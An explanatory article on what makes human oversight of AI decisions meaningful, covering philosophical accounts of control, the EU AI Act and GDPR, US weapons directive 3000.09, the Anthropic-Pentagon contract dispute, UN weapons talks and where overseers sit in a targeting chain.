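# Meaningful human oversight of AI decisions in high-stakes domains

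## When human oversight of an AI decision counts as meaningful

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Institutions rely on it most where a mistake can kill or injure someone or take away their liberty, as in military targeting, medicine, the courts and parts of public administration. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and diplomats at the United Nations weapons talks have argued for over a decade about how much human oversight a weapon needs.

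Assigning someone to oversee an AI system does not prevent harm by itself, because the overseer may have too little time or knowledge, or a stop button that does not work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its outputs or use create a risk. It warns that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they have no means to prevent.

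Lawyers, officers and engineers use "meaningful" and "effective" to distinguish oversight that works from oversight that exists only on paper. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats the two words as synonyms. It is hard to specify what oversight must do to qualify as either.

### Systems that decide, systems that recommend, and the two loops

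An AI system decides when its output takes effect without further human action, and recommends when a person considers the output along with other information and makes the formal decision. Software built to recommend is called a decision support system. For example, a judge uses one when consulting a program's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend before setting the sentence. The distinction between deciding and recommending is not always clear. The EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* ruling that merely producing a credit score can amount to an automated decision, as Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*.

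A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act without a person's approval, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, lists approval, monitoring and decision support as separate ways of involving people, though one system may combine them.

Britain's use of the Reaper drone in Afghanistan is a military example of a human in the loop. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British campaign group on weapons law, quotes a government statement that every use of the drone's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. The crews released 293 missiles and 52 guided bombs between May 2008 and October 2012, or six to seven weapons a month. A hospital has a human in the loop when an AI tool highlights possible bleeding on a head scan and gives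 a probability, and a radiologist then reads the scan and decides on treatment.

A ship's crew is on the loop with an anti-missile gun that can detect and engage an incoming missile by itself. The crew controls the gun largely by understanding its sensors and choosing where and for how long they run. In the June 2013 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a British minister told parliament that a few defensive systems could operate in automatic mode and that a person always set the parameters. Clinicians are also on the loop with an early-warning system in intensive care, which monitors patients and raises alerts unprompted. They can override its priorities, change its alarm thresholds or escalate the case of a patient it has missed.

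These labels apply to individual decisions, so one machine can have several. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for any driver to object. People can influence the braking only beforehand, by adjusting its sensitivity. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control, and much of a crew's control over an anti-missile gun is of this kind.

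### The demand for meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of the question of whether that sort of control is enough. In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal if the controlling system assessed the laws of war properly. Two years later a minister assured the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control".

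The group Article 36 argued in April 2013 that an assurance of human control meant little until someone defined control. A person sets the parameters of every mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so under a loose definition every weapon would count as being under human control. The group called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a specific object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

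This rested on an argument about the law itself. Commanders must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect, and no formula defines what is excessive. The ministry had treated deciding this as a hard problem for software, but Article 36 considered it a moral judgement, which has force as law because people who could do otherwise choose to comply.

Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked diplomats discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva that November at what point human control ceases to be meaningful. Article 36 (2015) later set a minimum, that control must involve more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it. The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before people agreed on what it meant. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*,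 from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over a weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. A recent NATO study found broad consensus that such control is necessary but differing views on what it entails, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*.

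### Tracking and tracing

The most developed philosophical answer comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The paper starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. On that theory, a person controls an action if the process that led to it would have responded to good reasons for acting differently, and if the process was the person's own. Someone with a phobia who sees every reason to go outside and still doesn't go fails the first condition, and someone who acts because of brainwashing fails the second. The paper extends both conditions to actions that people carry out through machines.

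Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond demonstrably to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. To do this, the system must track the relevant facts. For example, a system that reports whether children are present at a target tracks that fact only if, across a wide range of situations, it would report children when they are there and would not report them when they are absent. The system must also behave as the relevant people's reasons require, so that its behavior changes when what matters morally changes.

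A good record does not establish tracking. The two philosophers use the case of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf, but nobody could have learned this from its score on similar photographs. Checking for tracking therefore means changing the conditions and seeing whether the output changes for the right reason, which most accuracy figures don't measure.

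The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Responsibility can come from an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but chose to drink before driving.

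The demanding part is that the same person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate what the weapon can do. Tracing fails because no single person has both kinds of understanding, even though nobody means any harm and every post is filled.

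Some critics of autonomous weapons, among them Peter Asaro, say that a person must decide to start each attack close to the time it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda holds that careful targeting procedures before launch can suffice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since people can control things at a distance and through machines, but they doubt that existing procedures provide such control. An official duty to consider the relevant factors does not give anyone the capacity to do so. They cite a former war-crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to weigh before deploying such a weapon, which includes its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once.

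A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both of the account's conditions, so this kind of control ensures that someone can be held responsible but does not ensure good conduct. There is also no fixed answer to whose reasons a system should track, or how reliably. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) aims to resolve an ambiguity in the framework so that designers can apply it more easily.

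### What the overseer needs

Tracing requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, so an engineer at the manufacturer might satisfy it even if the officer at the screen understands nothing. Sterz and colleagues focus on the officer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions. These are easiest to understand by removing one at a time.

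Causal power means that the overseer can influence the system or its effects. How much they need depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a program that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault. Without causal power, even a well-informed, alert and conscientious person can only watch. Sterz and colleagues warn especially of pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or raising objections that go unread by default. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, still counts as a real one.

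Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to see that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it. Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and the errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager who sees only the score lacks epistemic access. They may want to be fair and have full authority to ignore the score, but they have no reason to ignore one that these errors have lowered. In Gaube and colleagues' case, the manager also has a tool that warns of transcription errors and bad audio, which gives them the information they need to use that authority.

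Self-control means that the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Drowsiness, drugs, a seizure or the job itself can remove it. Sterz and colleagues describe a person supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. The controls work and the screens show everything, but the supervisor is no longer attentive enough to use them. Speed alone doesn't rule out self-control on their account. They count someone who slams the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague, as acting with self-control.

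An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests. The paper gives the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overwrites the results of highly ranked applicants of colour. This person has the power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. Milder cases are probably more common. A manager who must invite only the strongest candidates has a motive to leave an unfair ranking alone, and an overseer who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand to avoid having to explain the change.

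On this view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues equate effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this reasoning, if an overseer could not have known about an error or could not have stopped it, the oversight failed and blaming the overseer is unfair. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers sometimes become scapegoats for designers and organisations.

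Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given use requires. An assessor can use their conditions to decide what to examine, but not to measure effectiveness. Knowledge sufficient for overseeing a ranking of job applicants would be far from sufficient for overseeing an air strike.

### What oversight is supposed to achieve

Part of the missing standard depends on the aim of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each harder to achieve than the one before. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, if the head-scan tool has an outage or receives a kind of scan it wasn't designed for, the radiologist reads the images unaided. To take over safely, the radiologist needs enough awareness of the situation.

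Detecting errors requires more of the radiologist because the tool keeps running and gives no sign of trouble. The radiologist has to notice that it has missed a bleed, or flagged one that isn't there, and decide whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error is detectable, how skilled the radiologist is, and whether the available intervention works.

The highest aim is synergy, in which the person corrects the system's wrong outputs and keeps the right ones, so that the two together do better than either would alone. Someone who overrides the system at every doubt will catch many of its mistakes but add new ones, so oversight at this level has to reduce risks from the overseer as well as the machine. Sterz and colleagues report that critics find little evidence that anyone can yet produce such gains reliably, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's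 output even against other evidence, although policies often assume that a person and a system will outperform the system alone.

### The person who approves everything

Many rules try to secure meaningful oversight by requiring a human signature. Baum and Laux argue that a required signature is not the same as oversight, because the person plays a different causal role in each. A human in the loop is constitutive of the decision, meaning that the process yields no output without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process finishes by default but the person can prevent or change the result. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A well-known scale of automation puts the two roles at adjacent levels, with a computer that acts if the human approves at level 5 and one that allows a limited time for a veto at level 6, but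 Baum and Laux consider them different in kind.

By one definition, an overseer is someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor a process and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Oversight in this sense is corrective, so a process can have a human in the loop and still have no oversight.

Suppose a targeting system proposes a hundred strikes, five of them on misidentified buildings, and an officer approves them all without looking. No strike would happen without the officer's approval, so the officer is in the loop by any definition. But a device that automatically approved every proposal would produce the same hundred strikes, including the five mistaken ones, so the officer makes no difference to which strikes take place. The arrangement meets the requirement for a positive human action on Article 36's list but fails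 the requirement for information.

A record of unbroken approval does not prove negligence, though. If all hundred proposals had been sound, a careful officer would have approved them all too. Baum and Laux count a person who watches and rightly does nothing as overseeing, because that person would have intervened if an output had been defective. A careful officer and a careless one differ in what they would have done with a bad proposal, which the approval log does not record. Finding out requires giving them a bad proposal, just as the husky in the snow was used to test the model.

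One may object that the definition decides too much by stipulation. An officer who studies each file and refuses some of them is plainly reducing risk, even though the process also needs that officer's approval to continue. Baum and Laux reply that such an officer has two roles, as a working part of the process and as a check on it. They accept that sometimes nobody else is available to do the checking. But the roles conflict, because a person who has to keep a process moving is in a poor position to question it. They suggest adding an independent reviewer elsewhere in the organisation, or designing the software to show when the person's judgement differs from an outside benchmark. Their reply still leaves the approval requirement with some value of its own, because if the officer falls asleep, nothing is approved, whereas a system that waits only for a veto carries on.

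Overseers can also lose their independence gradually, as the system shapes how they think. Baum and Laux return to the intensive-care clinician, who after long use of the warning system has learned to see danger in the patterns it flags. Even when the clinician overrules an alert, the system has partly shaped that judgement, so the clinician's review may miss exactly the errors that clinician and system now share.

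Anyone who sets up oversight, or has to judge an existing arrangement, can work through these requirements as five practical questions:

- Place: at what point in the decision does the person act, and can they still change the outcome there?
- Time: how long do they have for each case, and can they stay attentive over a whole shift?
- Information: do signs of trouble reach them, and can they notice those signs and read them correctly?
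- Testing: has anyone measured how the system behaves when conditions change, and how often the person catches its mistakes?
- Power: do they have the authority to refuse, does refusal take effect, and what does it cost them?

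## What laws and military rules require

The oversight rules for high-stakes AI decisions depend on where an organisation is and what it does. A hospital in Lyon must follow the European Union's AI Act and data protection law. An American air force unit follows a Pentagon directive. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The European and American rules both call for capable people who can step in, but neither defines how capable they must be.

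### The EU AI Act

The AI Act splits responsibility for oversight between two organisations. The provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk system, must design it so that people can oversee it in use. The deployer, such as a hospital or a welfare office, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Article 14 gives the purpose as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

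- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
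- intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

The manufacturer of the tool that flags bleeding on head scans would have to tell radiologists which bleeds the tool tends to miss and let them record a different finding. Understanding and interpretation belong to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, while overriding and stopping belong to what they call causal power. The duty concerning automation bias is less clear, because a radiologist who has attended a lecture on the bias is aware of it but may still follow the tool when it is wrong. The list also sets no minimum time per case and does not cover the overseer's motives.

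A provider could document all five abilities with a manual, a training course and an on-screen override button. This evidence would show that the overseer had the means to correct the system, but not how many of its errors the overseer would catch.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

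None of this covers a targeting system, because the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One reason, according to the Act's preamble, is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The exemption covers only those purposes, so if a police force adopts a system built for an army, the Act applies to the police use.

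The oversight duties are not yet in force for civilian systems either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' page *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that assess and supervise these systems.

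If a high-risk system reaches the market before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. A private clinic could therefore install a scan-reading tool in 2027 and keep using it without ever coming under Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that literacy. The European Union also exempted factory machinery from direct application of the AI Act's requirements and told the Commission to write matching ones into machinery law by August 2028.

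### Automated decisions under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

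Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human signature. If a clerk approves every refusal that a program recommends, the organisation can claim that a person made the decision. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 warn organisations against fabricating human involvement to escape Article 22. They require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

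In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned down a loan applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the facts put to the Court, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

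The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have rights against the lender, which could not explain the score, but no rights under Article 22 against the agency, which could explain it. Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on how its recipients use it. A welfare office that buys risk scores would need evidence that its staff weigh other information and sometimes depart from the score. But the Court set no threshold for "strongly", and neither a high rate of agreement nor an unbroken record of approvals proves that staff simply defer to the score.

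The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) examines why human involvement so often fails. The paper offers no legal interpretation, but it rejects several assumptions that organisations rely on when they put a person in charge of a system.

Two of these assumptions concern the technology. One is that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected. In a fatal 2016 crash, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The other is that a system will hand over to a person when a case is unusual, but it may have no mechanism for doing so, even when it registers high uncertainty. The EDPS cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, which Britain's health service used and which missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks.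 Article 14 requires overseers to detect anomalies, which is hardest in these cases because the system gives no signal that anything is wrong.

The EDPS also says that a decision can remain automated even when a person supervises it. In Durham, England, police officers used a program called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers formally decided whether to send someone to a rehabilitation programme, but in practice they often followed the score. The EDPS recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations, so that the organisation would oversee the software as if it acted alone. This goes further than *SCHUFA*, which concerned who owes duties to the person affected, because it would also change how an organisation designs its screens and procedures.

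Organisations also assume that the people they appoint have the authority to decide. In 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS also does not assume that people and machines will work well together. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, after pilots struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the nose down.

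### "Appropriate" human judgment in US weapons policy

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further human action, while semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. The department first issued the directive in 2012.

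The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks, the US government called it a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. It added that people can exercise judgment without manually controlling the weapon, through decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. On this reading, a commander who chooses a search area and a type of target before launch may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody sees the object that the weapon hits. This reading is difficult to reconcile with Article 36's demand for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

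The directive is more precise about the weapon itself. Developers must show in realistic tests that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must be understandable to trained operators, show its status, and offer clear steps for switching functions on and off. These are requirements for epistemic access and causal power, though an operator can only use a switch while the weapon remains in contact.

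Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. Most semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised defensive ones, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

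The directive does not ban any weapon, and as of 2019 none had needed the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the outlet that the 2023 revision was probably meant to encourage commanders and project managers, who now had a clear procedure to follow. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need". Congress has since required the department to report each waiver within 30 days after granting it, with the rationale, expected duration and a description of the weapon, according to the AI policy database AGORA.

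In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the order as part of a push to speed up military use of AI, which also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. The argument for annual review is that AI capabilities change so quickly that a policy from 2023 is already old. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the short timetable. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might trigger such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

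The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites a Defense Department statement that a human is always in the loop. That goes further than the 2023 directive, which permits weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Demand for such weapons is likely to grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that schedules a new command for unmanned forces to begin operating by October 2027.

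A rewrite would also have to settle what the directive covers. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A weapon's classification determines whether senior officials must review it. The directive governs weapon systems, so its senior review does not cover software that only recommends targets, such as the kind of decision support system that came under scrutiny after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new version would protect against harm from such recommendations.

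Congress could write limits into law that the department could not revise by itself. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

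### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed, drawing on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

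Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rejected any limits imposed by a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. A company knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do, but nobody elected it to decide how a country fights. Allowing "any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it seems, because the main American limits on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

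The government's lawyers also argued in court that the department had to be able to trust its supplier because AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that it could not evaluate them as it would physical hardware, as reported in NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But a model from a trusted supplier would also be hard to evaluate, and Directive 3000.09 requires evidence that a weapon will behave as expected.

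The courts have disagreed about the case, partly because the Pentagon acted under two different statutes. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they probably violated Anthropic's rights to due process and free speech. In August a San Francisco judge ruled one of the two designations unlawful. But a Pentagon official insisted that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

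On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had enough grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The ruling left the exclusion in place, and a government lawyer had said that the Pentagon planned to stop using the company's products by the end of September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

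### The UN weapons talks and the US-China statements

International law already limits every attack, whatever weapon is used. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and avoid excessive civilian harm. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. None of these rules specifies what a person must do while an autonomous weapon operates.

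Governments have tried to fill that gap through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The convention's expert group agreed in 2023 that states should limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and should train its operators. In 2024 and 2025 the group discussed drafts that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording combines the American term with the one campaigners prefer, but "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate".

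The convention's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted one, according to Jurist. They argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the convention's 128 parties as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

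The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. It also relied on an earlier paper in which it had argued that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests. Because decisions required consensus, their opposition was enough to block a negotiating mandate.

The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control. The compromise keeps the United States and Russia in the process,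 but either can still block a binding text in 2028.

The United States and China made a separate political commitment that month, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. "Involved" could describe an officer who studies each target or one who approves a hundred without reviewing them. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, the two countries had already made a narrower and clearer promise that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

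### Who oversees, and who checks

| Rule | Who must oversee | What they must be able to do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | People the deployer assigns, with competence, training and authority | Understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias | Providers themselves for most stand-alone systems, outside assessors for many products, and national authorities |
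| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone at the organisation responsible for the decision | Reconsider the case and change the outcome | Data protection authorities and courts, often after a complaint |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | Exercise "appropriate" judgment, understand the controls, and activate or deactivate functions | Senior Pentagon officials, unless they exempt the weapon or waive review; Congress receives notice of waivers |
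| UN weapons talks | Not settled | Exercise "context-appropriate" judgement and control, in draft wording | Nobody yet |

A person refused a loan can complain to an authority independent of the lender and go to court, where a judge can ask how the credit score affected the decision. People near a target cannot contest an air strike beforehand, and the officials who review the weapon work for the department that wants to use it. Secrecy explains part of this difference, since a military cannot publish how its targeting works. But a security-cleared inspector outside the chain of command could still examine the tests, approvals and refusals.

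None of these rules requires overseers to catch a minimum share of wrong outputs. An organisation can therefore comply without knowing whether its overseers would notice a mistake. It can measure this only if overseers see each case while they can still change the outcome.

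## Choosing where in a decision a person must act

An organisation has to decide where in the process to put its overseers before it can measure how many errors they catch. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which is widely used, divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an option and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A targeting system can therefore have a human in the loop when it selects a target, while software does nearly all the gathering and analysis.

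Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide what to automate and how far, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Later researchers questioned how well such models predict performance. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four stages are more useful for finding where an error can enter than for predicting whether a person will catch it.

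### One air strike in four stages

Suppose an air force has three days to plan a strike on a warehouse that its target database lists as an ammunition store. The entry gives coordinates, a category and the date when an analyst last checked it. Software gathers more information from drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and informants' reports. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) describes Lattice, a battle-management platform made by the American company Anduril, which combines data from many sensors and can recommend sending a drone where the data are poor. At this stage a person can still change almost everything. They can order a new photograph, ask someone who knows the street what the building is for, or add the building to a list of protected sites. But an outdated entry can look just like a current one, so someone has to check whether it is still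 correct.

The software then analyses this material, partly by working out which reports concern the same thing. If radar gives a vehicle's speed as 45 mph and a camera gives 38, it has to estimate whether there is one vehicle or two. In the warehouse case, it might connect trucks that arrive at night with an intercepted call about a delivery, and raise its estimate of the probability that the building holds ammunition. At this stage an analyst can still read the call transcript, consider whether the delivery was food, and ask which reports the software set aside. This is harder for the next person, who may see only a symbol on a map with a confidence score.

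The software selects an option by comparing the warehouse with other targets and proposing a weapon, an aircraft and an hour. An officer can reject the proposal, ask for a smaller bomb or wait until the street is empty. A smaller bomb or a later hour can protect the neighbours, but does little for people inside the building if it isn't an ammunition store.

Finally, an aircraft flies to the area and releases a weapon that steers itself to the coordinates. The crew can hold fire if they see something unexpected, and with some weapons they can divert or abort the attack after release, but otherwise nobody can change the outcome at this stage.

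Suppose the army that owned the warehouse emptied it a year ago, displaced families moved in, and nobody updated the entry. The approving officer's file contains the right coordinates, an analysis that fits the listing and a recommendation for a suitable weapon. A careful officer could read every page and still approve the strike, since only information from outside the file would reveal the mistake. The file can also omit alternatives. If the software ranked a remote depot fortieth and showed the officer only the top ten, the officer could not choose the depot, even if striking it would have achieved the same aim with nobody nearby.

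Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene of a murder, and that the accused has the same type of gun as the killer. The officer leaves out video evidence of an alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent person. The charge needed her signature, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. Human approval did not prevent the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, either.

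Bode (2025) points out in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that military decisions of this kind take place across many locations and networked systems. Few people can follow a target through all four stages, so making the last person more careful is not enough.

### Three layers of oversight

Some of the people who can catch a fault never handle individual cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone watches the system as it works and can correct a single output before it causes harm. In systemic oversight, people review many cases together to retrain the model, redesign it or change how it is used. In compliance oversight, people check whether the organisation is meeting its legal and contractual duties, and can force it to act.

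| Layer | Head scans | Hiring | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient | A hiring manager checks one applicant's sound quality and transcription errors | Controllers compare the software's conflict alerts and predicted flight paths with radar and other evidence |
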